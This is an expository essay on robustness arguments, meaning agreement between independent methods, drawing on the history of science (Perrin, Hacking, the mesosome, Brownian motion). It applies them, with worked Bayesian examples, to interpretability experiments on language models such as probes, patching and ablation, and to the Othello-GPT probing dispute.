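The value of agreement between methods depends on whether they could all have gone wrong for the same reason. For example, if the true statements in a dataset also tend to be the familiar ones, a probe and a patching experiment can both support H when H is false. Still, scientists have long treated agreement between different methods, which philosophers call robustness, as some of the best evidence they can get, and in several famous cases they were right.

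### Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number

At the start of the twentieth century, scientists still argued about whether atoms and molecules exist. Historians largely credit the French physicist Jean Perrin with ending the argument by measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen or in the equivalent quantity of any other substance.

One of Perrin's methods relied on a comparison with the atmosphere. Air gets thinner with height, and a gas with heavier molecules thins faster. The density of oxygen at 0 °C halves about every 5 kilometres. Perrin suspended tiny resin grains of nearly equal size in water and counted them at different heights under a microscope. In his most careful experiment, their number halved every 6 thousandths of a millimetre, a distance roughly 800 million times shorter. If the grains behave like very large molecules, each must weigh roughly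 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for buoyancy. Perrin knew the size and density of a grain, so he could work out its weight, then the weight of a molecule, and then Avogadro's number.

In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), he set the results of this method beside those of others:

| Method | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Thinning of grains with height, dilute suspension | 68 |
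| The same, more concentrated suspension | 62 |
| Chance fluctuations in the concentration of grains | 60 |
| Random drift of grains | 64 |
| Random rotation of grains | 65 |
| Scattering of light in a fluid near its critical point | 75 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 64 |
| Electric charge on microscopic dust | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62 to 70 |

The modern value is 60.2. All but one of these figures are higher, so their errors may have been partly related, but they were too small to undermine the conclusion that molecules exist.

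Coko explains in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* why the agreement was so persuasive. The methods rested on different theories about different phenomena. Most of the researchers had also worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so they could not have adjusted their figures to match. Finally, the answer could in principle have been any number from zero upwards, so methods that were wrong would probably have given different wrong numbers. Interpretability rarely has this last advantage, because the claim being tested is often either true or false, and two methods that are both wrong about such a claim always agree.

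### Why independent failures are unlikely to coincide

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gave the general argument by comparing a chain of reasoning with several separate routes to the same conclusion. If each step in a chain fails with probability $p$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. But if each of $n$ separate routes fails with probability $p$, and the failures are independent, the probability that they all fail is

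$$p^n$$

If each step in a ten-step chain fails 5 per cent of the time, the chain fails about 40 per cent of the time. Three independent chains like this all fail together only about 6 per cent of the time.

Agreement between methods counts for much less when they share a weakness. If three methods each fail independently with probability 0.1, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that an assumption behind all three is false, and they all fail when it is, the probability of joint failure rises to $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051$. Adding more methods that rely on the same assumption cannot bring it below 0.05.

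Hacking, in *Microscopes*, describes a case where the methods had little in common. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. To check whether the microscope was creating the dots, researchers mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope. They then stained the slices with a fluorescent dye and photographed them through a light microscope. The same arrangement of dots appeared in the same lettered squares. One microscope relies on transmitted electrons and the other on re-emitted light, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both processes produced the same false pattern. His mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures.

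Hacking adds that such agreement is an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief. Here the two microscopes also examined the same slices. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that either microscope created the dots, but it is weaker evidence against the dots coming from something that happened to the platelets before imaging.

### The mesosome

This gap mattered in bacteriology. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside *Bacillus* cells, which Philip Fitz-James named the mesosome in 1960. According to Stegenga and Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), he had preserved the bacteria with several fixation techniques and had seen mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes. He also claimed to have seen them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several species, and research into their function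 continued into the 1970s.

Most scientists eventually decided that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because of new ways of fixing bacteria. Stegenga and Menon think the earlier results all depended on a shared technique for preparing the samples. This dependence was harder to see at the time, because Fitz-James had varied his preparations and had some reason to think he had varied them enough.

Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed as a test of what is real, because electron microscopists had spent 15 years treating images from a variety of preparations as evidence for the mesosome, a structure that wasn't there. Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* that the case against the mesosome also rested on robust evidence, once researchers looked at results that did not share the same assumptions. Robert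 Hudson rejected both robustness and Culp's defence of it, arguing that microbiologists had trusted the technique they thought most reliable, not the number of techniques that agreed.

Hudson reads Perrin in the same way. He argues that the experiment with grains at different heights was the reliable one, and that Perrin used it to check the others. Coko replies that no single measurement could have established both Avogadro's number and the many uncertain assumptions needed to measure it, and that Perrin used the agreement between measurements to support both. Coko gives good historical evidence for this. But Hudson is right that agreement should not automatically decide which result to accept, since it can be right to trust a single method with low error rates over several poor ones.

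Methods that share a step can still reach a correct conclusion. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues correctly concluded that a substance able to transform one type of bacterium into another was DNA. They gave six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight and its response to several enzymes. Critics fairly objected that all six tests used the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5 per cent protein without anyone detecting it.

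### Two kinds of independence

Stegenga and Menon distinguish two senses in which evidence can be independent. Methods are *ontically* independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, as Hacking's two microscopes do. Results can also be *conditionally* independent, which lets us multiply their likelihood ratios. Conditional independence, unlike ontic independence, guarantees that two supporting results are stronger together than either is alone.

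They show the difference with an invented murder in La Jolla, California. Half of the suspects live there. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene. Ten suspects would fit their percentages as follows:

| | Blond | Type A blood | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five suspects from La Jolla | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Five suspects from elsewhere | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five blond suspects are from La Jolla, so the hair evidence raises the probability that the murderer lives there from 0.5 to 0.6. The blood evidence alone also raises it to 0.6. But only one of the three suspects with both traits is from La Jolla, so the two clues together lower the probability to 0.33. This happens because of how the two traits overlap among the suspects, even though the hair and blood tests have nothing in common.

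Suppose a researcher thinks that one of two attention heads, A or B, does a certain job alone, and tests this by ablating each head separately. If the researcher is right, only ablating A harms the model's performance 40 per cent of the time, only ablating B does so 40 per cent of the time, and both do so 20 per cent of the time because of experimental error. If many heads share the job instead, both ablations do harm 40 per cent of the time and neither does 60 per cent of the time. Harm from ablating A therefore favours the researcher's claim by 0.6 to 0.4, as does harm from ablating B, but harm from both counts against it by 2 to 1.

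Stegenga and Menon admit that their examples are contrived and do not say that such cases are common. More practically, they argue that researchers can seldom know whether conditional independence holds, since they would need to know how often *pairs* of results occur when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Even where it holds, it guarantees only some increase in support, not the near-certainty that people often infer from agreement. Jonah Schupbach goes further and rejects probabilistic independence as the right notion of diversity.

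Whether two methods are independent also depends on the claim being tested. *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) compares two kinds of brain scan. Functional MRI tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the currents that neurons produce. The two are fairly independent as evidence that a brain area is active, but much less so as evidence about what the area does, because researchers interpret both with the same assumptions about which functions belong where. Similarly, a probe and a patching experiment may have unrelated errors about whether layer 15 carries something that differs between two sets of statements. But if both experiments use the same statements to define truth, they share any error about whether what differs is truth.

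Stegenga and Menon explain that shared assumptions matter only when they are doubtful. For example, every method that examines activations assumes that the software multiplies matrices correctly, but this is a fairly safe assumption.

### What interpretability methods share

Doubtful assumptions can be hard to notice even when many people are looking. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits that benefit a whole group. Nearly all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Biologists with different sympathies had built the models, but each model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and all five worked against group selection. The problem came to light after Michael Wade's experiment on flour beetles, in which group selection had a strong effect.

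Interpretability tools have at least five doubtful things in common.

| What the methods share | Methods that often depend on it | How they could all go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dataset | Probes, steering with a probe's direction, the search for matching dictionary features | Another property goes with the label in this dataset |
| Contrast prompts | Activation patching, attribution, learned directions | The prompts differ in more than the intended fact |
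| Concepts as linear directions | Linear probes, steering, ablation of a direction, dictionary features | The network stores the concept in another form |
| Feature dictionary | Feature rankings, masks over features, ablation of features | The dictionary leaves out part of what matters |
| Output metric | Patching, attribution, ablation, many learned masks | The metric moves for an unrelated reason |

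Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment with Toronto and Chicago shows how agreement between methods can count for little. The two statements differ in truth, but one also mentions a Canadian city and the other an American one. An attribution score computed from the same two prompts would probably agree with the patching result, whichever difference was responsible. Both methods would also measure how much more likely the model is to output TRUE than FALSE, so a component that merely made "TRUE" more likely would appear important in both results.

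Linearity is a harder case because so many tools depend on it. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) discuss a similar worry about scientific models in *Robustness analysis*. A result that holds in every version of a model tells us about the world only if we have reason to think that one of those versions is accurate. Similarly, if a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder and a search for a steering direction all fail to find a concept, they may have ruled out only linear ways of storing it. A nonlinear probe or a patch of the whole activation would add more evidence than a fourth linear method would.

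Methods can also become dependent on each other through how researchers develop them. Stegenga (2009) notes in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones, so their later agreement is not surprising. Conmy and colleagues' test of their program against published circuits has this weakness.

### A confound in the shared data

We can use invented rates to calculate how much a shared dataset weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose a hypothesis H has an initial probability of 0.5. With sound data, each of two methods gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, and their errors are independent. But there is a 0.3 probability that the dataset contains a confound, such as familiarity, which makes both methods give a positive result whether or not H is true.

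For one method,

$$P(\text{yes}\mid H) = 0.3 + 0.7\times 0.9 = 0.93 \qquad P(\text{yes}\mid\neg H) = 0.3 + 0.7\times 0.2 = 0.44$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.93/0.44 ≈ 2.1, and one yes raises belief in H to 0.68. Someone who took the two methods to be independent would square this ratio and reach 0.82 after a second yes. The correct calculation puts the confound in only once:

$$\frac{P(\text{both yes}\mid H)}{P(\text{both yes}\mid\neg H)} = \frac{0.3 + 0.7\times 0.9^2}{0.3 + 0.7\times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.867}{0.328} \approx 2.6$$

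Belief in H rises only to 0.73. The probability of a confound rises from 0.3 to 0.50, because the methods always agree when there is a confound but often disagree when the data are sound.

Adding more methods with the same dataset eventually makes things worse:

| Methods that all say yes | Belief in H | Belief if we wrongly assume independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
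| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.64 | more than 0.99 |

Even if H is true and the data are sound, ten methods that each miss 10 per cent of the time will all give positive results only 35 per cent of the time. Ten positive results out of ten are therefore better evidence of a confound than of H, and they leave belief in H slightly lower than a single positive result did.

If the methods disagree, one returning yes and the other no, this confound cannot be present, since it would have made both return yes. The yes then has its full ratio of 4.5, the no has a ratio of 1/8, and belief in H falls to 0.36. Assuming independence would give 0.21, which is too low.

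A researcher with one positive result would learn more by testing on new data than by applying another method to the same data. If the second method used a separate dataset, with its own 0.3 probability of a confound, two positive results would put the probability that the claim is true at 0.82. If the researcher could also show that neither dataset had a confound, that probability would be 0.95.

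### Triangulation with known biases

Epidemiologists face this problem constantly because they often cannot run experiments. Many of them use "triangulation" to mean listing the main bias each available method is likely to have, then combining methods whose biases are unrelated or, better still, run in known opposite directions.

Suppose researchers want to know whether breastfeeding raises children's IQ. In a country where richer mothers breastfeed more, a simple comparison will exaggerate any benefit, since wealth also helps children do well on tests, while in a country where poorer mothers breastfeed more, it will understate the benefit. If breastfed children score higher in both countries, wealth cannot be the whole explanation. If the gap is 5 points in the first country and 2 in the second, and there is no other bias, the true effect is probably in between. Comparing siblings could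 add a third result that removes most differences in family wealth, but it has a different weakness, because a mother may have had a reason for breastfeeding one child and not the other.

This approach also partly answers Stegenga's objection that robustness is least useful when scientists most need help, because methods often disagree. He found, for instance, that clinical experience and mathematical models pointed to opposite answers on whether influenza spreads through the air. But if researchers know which way each method tends to err, a disagreement can still narrow the range of plausible answers, as it does for the two countries.

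A learned direction and an ablation would be a suitable pair for H. The researcher first uses distributed alignment search to find a direction at layer 15 that shifts the model's answers, then ablates the whole layer-15 activation over the closing punctuation by replacing it with its average over true and false statements. The search is biased towards positive results because it selects for large effects, and the ablation is biased towards null results because of self-repair.

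The two experiments should also share as little else as possible. The direction could come from statements about cities, with TRUE and FALSE as the answers. The ablation could use another subject, with Yes and No as the answers, and include many familiar falsehoods and obscure truths. Replacing the whole activation avoids assuming that truth lies along a single direction.

Suppose the learned direction gives a positive result with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false, while the ablation does so with probability 0.5 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false. If the errors are independent, an initial belief of 0.5 changes as follows:

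| Learned direction | Ablation | Belief in H |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | 0.94 |
| Effect | No effect | 0.45 |
| No effect | Effect | 0.56 |
| No effect | No effect | 0.06 |

When the learned direction and the ablation agree, their agreement is strong evidence either way, because the result goes against the bias of one of them. When the learned direction works and the ablation doesn't, each result is the one its method's bias favours, so belief hardly moves. If two methods both leaned towards positive results, with the same rates as the learned direction, two positive results would raise belief only to 0.71, even with independent errors.

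These figures assume the ablation is biased towards a null result. A control task, such as asking the model what the statement is about, would help check this. If the ablated model also fails this task, the ablation's false-positive rate is probably well above 0.05, and the 0.94 is too high.

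## Finding the cause of a disagreement

When a learned direction shifts a model's answers and an ablation leaves them unchanged, the two results together barely change the researcher's confidence in H, and the researcher has to find out why they differ. Stegenga thinks scientists usually face this kind of disagreement. He argues that philosophers have based their view of robustness on successes such as Perrin's, but that different methods rarely agree in ordinary research. He calls robustness "worse than useless" when methods disagree, because using several methods created the problem.

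### Stegenga's challenge and a reply

Stegenga divides discordance into two problems. Results are *inconsistent* when one kind of experiment supports a claim and another supports its denial. They are *incongruous* when their forms are not directly comparable. For example, a probe yields an accuracy, patching yields a change in log probability, and a sparse autoencoder yields a list of features. To use all three as evidence about H, a researcher has to add assumptions, for instance that a network uses whatever a probe can easily read. If those assumptions are implausible, it is unclear whether the results concern the same hypothesis.

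His example is how influenza spreads, based on the evidence available in 2009. Clinicians tended to believe that it spread only by contact, which includes large droplets that travel short distances. Outbreaks almost never showed the scattered pattern typical of airborne viruses, and nurses and doctors rarely caught influenza from patients unless they had given them close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also spread through the air. They cited a case in which one passenger infected many others on an aircraft that sat on the ground for hours, and mathematical models of how far droplets from a sneeze travel. Health departments still had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. The British guideline said that the "balance of evidence" favoured contact and large droplets, but did not specify how that evidence was weighed.

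Stegenga is right that this is not a method. Likelihood ratios would provide one, but nobody knew how often a map of infections on an aircraft is misleading. Still, the two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Influenza may usually spread by contact but sometimes through the air, for example when people sit in a closed cabin for hours. Researchers could therefore use the disagreement to choose what to study next, such as other outbreaks in closed spaces.

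In *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, Hey draws on clinical research to defend robustness as an aim of scientific inquiry. If scientists work towards agreement, a mismatch gives them a reason to find out which difference between the experiments caused it. This is a good answer to the charge that robustness is useless, though some decisions, such as a hospital's purchase of masks, have to be made before the research ends.

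### Strength and security

In *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, Staley (2004) distinguishes the *strength* of evidence from the *security* of an evidence claim. Strength is how strongly a result supports a hypothesis if the experiment's assumptions hold, and security is how well the claim would survive if one of those assumptions failed. A null patching result might be fairly strong evidence against H, at 4.5 to 1, but the claim is insecure if it depends on later components not compensating for the patch and nobody has checked this.

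A second method can make a claim more secure by supporting an assumption behind the first result, or by providing back-up evidence if that assumption fails. Staley compares this to an engineer with spare material, who can either reinforce a bridge's pilings or build extra ones.

Physicists at Fermilab strengthened a result in this way in 1994, when they announced evidence for the top quark. A top quark nearly always decays into a bottom quark and another particle, so they searched for collisions that had produced bottom quarks. One algorithm found six such collisions. Two other algorithms, using the same detector but partly different assumptions, together confirmed five of the six.

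That agreement would have meant little if the algorithms tended to make the same mistakes. The physicists therefore measured the rate of false identifications in a control sample. When the first algorithm made a mistake there, at least one of the others repeated it only about 20 per cent of the time. If all six original identifications had been mistakes, we would expect about one confirmation. Five or more would occur roughly once in 600 tries, assuming the mistakes were independent.

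Staley uses the term *discriminant validation* for checking that methods do not agree when what they are meant to detect is absent. He thinks philosophers have neglected it. In interpretability, researchers could run a probe and a patching experiment on a model that cannot judge the statements, and see whether both still give positive results.

### Brownian motion and the elimination of rivals

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach bases his account of robustness on ruling out rival hypotheses. On his view, a new method adds support when the target hypothesis predicts that the method will give the same result again and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts that it won't. Other differences between the methods don't matter.

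His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen from the plant *Clarkia pulchella*, suspended in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation, then suspected the grains' unusual size and shape. But pollen of other shapes, from other plants, moved in the same way. Another possible cause was a sexual drive in pollen, but other organic material moved too. A vital force in all organic matter was still possible until Brown saw the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx.

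Later physicists changed the fluid, the container and the lighting, and the Brownian motion persisted. In 1905 Einstein explained it as the effect of moving molecules in the fluid. Perrin reviewed these experiments and concluded that the cause could not lie in the particles or in anything outside the liquid.

Many of these experiments were nearly identical. The tests with pollen and powdered stone were far from independent, because they shared the water, the lighting and the method of suspension, and a fault in any of these could have affected both results. Yet changing from pollen to stone ruled out a vital force. Looking at the same pollen through a completely different kind of microscope would have been a bigger change, but it would have left a vital force as plausible as before.

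To make this precise, Schupbach uses a measure of how well a hypothesis $h$ explains a result $e$:

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h\mid e) - P(h\mid \neg e)}{P(h\mid e) + P(h\mid \neg e)}$$

It is 1 if $h$ makes $e$ certain, 0 if $h$ is irrelevant to $e$, and −1 if $h$ rules $e$ out. Let $E$ stand for the results so far, $R$ for the same result obtained by a new method, and $H'$ for the rival. A new result strengthens the case for $H$ under five conditions:

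1. The researcher already has the results $E$.
2. Both hypotheses explain them, so $\mathcal{E}(E,H)$ and $\mathcal{E}(E,H')$ are above 0.
3. The hypotheses compete. Either they cannot both be true, or $H$ explains nothing more about $E$ once we accept $H'$, so that $\mathcal{E}(E,H\mid H') \le 0$.
4. Given $E$, $H$ strongly explains getting $R$, and $H'$ strongly explains not getting it: $\mathcal{E}(R,H\mid E) \approx 1$ and $\mathcal{E}(\neg R,H'\mid E) \approx 1$.
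5. The researcher gets $R$.

Suppose that after the experiments on organic matter, someone assigns a probability of 0.3 to moving molecules as the cause, 0.5 to a vital force, and 0.2 to all other explanations together. Stone dust should move with probability 0.02 if the cause is a vital force, and 0.98 otherwise. Both scores in the fourth condition are then 0.96. When the dust moves, the probability of a vital force drops from 0.5 to 0.02, and the probability of moving molecules rises from 0.3 to 0.59.

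Schupbach shows that, when the hypotheses are mutually exclusive, the size of this gain depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results. If belief in the vital force had started at 0.05 and belief in other explanations at 0.65, belief in molecules would have risen only from 0.30 to 0.32. Ruling out a rival also helps the other remaining hypotheses. In the original example, belief in the unnamed explanations nearly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.39, because the experiment did not rule them out.

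### Does the account extend to models?

Schupbach also applies his account to scientific models that agree. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for Brownian motion but argues that it fails for many models. Moving molecules can explain why stone dust jiggles. But even if a treatment will eradicate a disease, that alone cannot explain why two computer models predict that it will. We also have to assume that both models are adequate for the task, and not just by luck.

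This causes problems when the models make incompatible assumptions, for example about how clouds form. Someone who thinks that at most one of two climate models can be adequate must assign zero probability to the explanation that both are. Someone who thinks the difference between them is irrelevant expects them to agree anyway, so no rival explanation predicts a disagreement. Harris adds that a person who is unsure which of these views is right is no better off.

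That last step is doubtful. Someone who is unsure can give some probability to "clouds don't matter here and both models are adequate" and some to "the first model's result came from its assumptions about clouds". These explanations predict different results from the second model, so comparing the models can still help tell them apart.

Harris also shows that agreement can be valuable without a shared explanation. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not who. The more people who independently name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is one of them. More opinions therefore help, even though the people who agree can't all have seen the murder.

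Probes and patching experiments measure the network itself, so they are closer to Brown's experiments than to climate models. Sparse autoencoders fall in between, because if two dictionaries yield similar truth features, any explanation of the similarity has to include the claim that both represent the network adequately.

### When a probe succeeds and patching does nothing

Schupbach wrote about methods that agree, but his reasoning also applies when methods disagree if we treat the pair of conflicting results as the thing to explain. Suppose a probe classifies statements as true or false with 95 per cent accuracy from the layer-15 activation over their closing punctuation. A researcher then patches that activation along the probe's direction, using values from true statements, but the model still answers FALSE to false statements.

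The researcher should first check that the experiment could have detected an effect. One way is to use the same code to patch at the end of the prompt, which should change the answer, as it did for Marks and Tegmark. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the code or the output measure. The estimate should also be precise, since "zero, give or take half the expected effect" rules out very little.

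If the null result survives, each possible explanation needs an experiment for which it makes a distinctive prediction.

| Possible explanation | Experiment | If the explanation is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confound in the data | Test the probe on familiar falsehoods and obscure truths | The probe follows familiarity | The probe follows truth |
| Wrong direction | Patch the whole activation | The answer moves | The answer stays |
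| Wrong layer or position | Patch whole activations elsewhere | The answer moves in some places | The answer stays everywhere |
| Patch outside the normal range | Repeat it with later neurons held within their normal ranges | The answer moves | The answer stays |
| Compensation | Repeat it with opposing later components frozen | The answer moves | The answer stays |
| Present but unused | Stop later tokens from attending to the punctuation after layer 15 | Answers stay correct | Answers get worse |

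These explanations have different consequences for H. If the model represents truth there but does not use it, H is false. If the probe picked up a confound, its result no longer supports H, but H could still be true. If the model compensated for the patch or the direction was poorly chosen, the null result does not count against H. If H names the wrong layer, it needs to name a different one. If the patch pushed the network outside its normal range, the null result is only weak evidence for or against H.

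**Confounds.** The test on new statements comes first because it takes little compute and needs no intervention. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on the full activation of Chameleon-7B could separate spatial tasks from others at every layer. They attributed this to task vocabulary, such as "True" and "and", so the probe's success did not show where the model represented anything spatial.

Mismatches can have other causes, though. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a study of Japanese–English models that would treat an accurate probe combined with a low rate of changed answers as evidence of a confound. But the same results would occur if the model didn't use the information the probe detects, or if the steering direction were poor.

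**Direction and layer.** A researcher who patches the whole activation doesn't have to guess how the network stores truth. The replacement activation should come from true statements about various other subjects, so that truth is the main thing they have in common. If the answer changes, the researcher can then look for the relevant direction within the activation.

A probe can work perfectly at the wrong layer for an intervention. In Chameleon-7B, a probe restricted to the direction that Zhang and colleagues used for their interventions was informative from the input up to layer 15. Intervening had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's accuracy did not single out that layer. Similarly, the object tokens in the last layers of Huang and Chang's counting network were readable but had no effect.

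An example with invented numbers shows how one of these experiments changes a researcher's assessment of the disagreement. Suppose the probe has passed the test for confounds and the researcher is confident about the layer and the range. H is true under the first two explanations below and false under the third.

| Explanation | Initial belief | Chance that a whole-activation patch moves the answer | Belief if it moves | Belief if it stays |
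|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Compensation | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Present but unused | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

If the answer changes, the combined probability of the first two explanations rises from 0.55 to 0.83. If it doesn't, their combined probability falls to 0.38, and compensation accounts for nearly all of that. In that case, the next experiment should distinguish compensation from disuse rather than test a fifth direction within the same activation, which would waste time.

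**Compensation or disuse.** To test for compensation, the researcher measures how much each later component contributes to the answer with and without the patch. If the patch makes some components push the answer towards TRUE and others push against it, the researcher freezes the opposing components at their unpatched values and runs the patch again. Because the opposing components are selected by their effect, the researcher should choose them on one set of statements and test them on another, and freeze an equal number of random components for comparison. If the network does not use the information, the patch should not make any components push towards TRUE.

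Blocking attention to the punctuation tests more directly whether the model fails to use the information stored there. That information can reach the answer only if later tokens attend to that position, so blocking their attention keeps all of it from reaching the answer, whatever direction encodes it. But the model may store a second copy at another word, so the researcher has to block attention to every position where a probe can read truth before concluding that the model does not use it.

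Barez and colleagues point out that removing information tests whether the behaviour depends on it, while patching it in tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. If a model needs two signals to answer TRUE, patching in either one alone could fail to produce that answer, even though removing either one could still make the model perform worse.

### Checking the normal range

Interventions often put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this happens with many methods and that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can switch on a dormant pathway, as in the subspace patching illusion.

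Many researchers check for general disruption by measuring how unusual the altered activation is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares steered, patched and noised activations in Gemma 3 with natural variation across 3,000 trials. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99, which the paper also treats as normal. But 95 per cent of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a value of 0.991 would be unusual. The paper's better argument is that the interventions disturbed several token positions by similar amounts, but only those at one position affected the model's behaviour, which general disruption would not explain.

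Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify interventions that work for the wrong reason. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on all the test prompts but could switch on when an intervention pushed the network into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could then turn the pathways off and see which successful interventions had depended on them.

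One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, distance from the nearest natural activation did worse than chance (50 per cent) at identifying successes that relied on a hidden pathway. When one such success was paired with a success that didn't rely on a hidden pathway, the first had the greater distance only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of pathway.

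Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. Their test keeps each neuron in those layers within the range it takes in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. When a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the test ranked the pair correctly 82 to 100 per cent of the time. They designed the test for interventions that succeed, so using it to explain a null result, as in the table of experiments, is an extrapolation.

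The test is more important for checking positive results found later in the procedure. A researcher who suspects a poor direction may use distributed alignment search to find a better one. On the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100 per cent of that method's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, when these were of the kind the test can detect. If the effect of a newly found direction disappears when later neurons are kept within their normal ranges, it does not support H.

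### When the procedure fails

Sometimes no available experiment can separate the remaining explanations. Liu and Chen also planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range and made only the combination of values unusual. On the three larger models, their basic test then ranked pairs correctly only 39 to 70 per cent of the time. A more elaborate version raised this to 73 to 85 per cent in most cases, but to only 48 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on the "he" or "she" task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how several different circuits can similarly produce identical patching effects. More patching of the same kind will not distinguish them. Until someone invents a test that can, researchers can only list the surviving explanations and give each a rough probability.

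Several explanations may also be true together. The researcher might have chosen a poor direction in a network that also compensates for changes. Patching the whole activation alone would then have no effect because the network compensates, and freezing later components alone would have no effect because the direction is poor. Each explanation would seem to have failed its test. Only doing both at once would change the network's answer, which is a reason to test the most likely pairs of explanations before giving up on H.

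Running many tests creates the opposite risk. If six experiments each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent. A defender of H who keeps trying until the answer changes will often succeed. Fixing the rules of interpretation in advance helps here too, as does checking any positive result on new statements.

The hardest case is when the true explanation is not on the list. Suppose patching the whole activation does nothing at any layer and freezing later components changes nothing, but blocking attention to the punctuation makes the answers worse. Nothing on the list explains this combination. The model might use the punctuation to detect where the statement ends, and answer less accurately without it. Truth might then be readable over the punctuation without affecting the answer. If so, blocking attention to the punctuation should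 do just as much damage when the prompt asks what the statement is about, which does not depend on whether the statement is true.

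## Two disputes over small networks and how they were settled

One of the best-known disputes in interpretability was about a small network that had learned a board game. The explanation that resolved it was not among those first considered. A second dispute, about networks that combine permutations, ended with a stricter test. Researchers understood both tasks completely, so we can work out what a careful observer should have believed at each stage.

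### A board that linear probes could not find

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs on the board, so it can be recorded as a list of at most 60 squares.

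Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. The training data included no board or rules, but the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

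They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Probe | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25.4% |

Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. The researchers concluded that the network uses an internal representation of the board, but not a simple linear one.

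The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry about nonlinear probes, that the probe itself might have computed the board. The results from the random network make this less likely, because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe did barely better there than the linear one. Together with the intervention, this was good evidence in 2022 that Othello-GPT tracked the board.

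The evidence that the representation was nonlinear was weaker, because the linear probe that failed had assumed both that the network stores the board linearly and that it stores each disc by colour. Suppose an observer had given a probability of 0.4 to a linear code for colour, 0.2 to some other linear code, and 0.4 to a nonlinear one. The failure rules out only the first, so the probabilities of the other two rise to 1/3 and 2/3. An observer who had not thought of other linear codes would have wrongly become certain that the code was nonlinear.

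### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with 75 per cent with the old ones.

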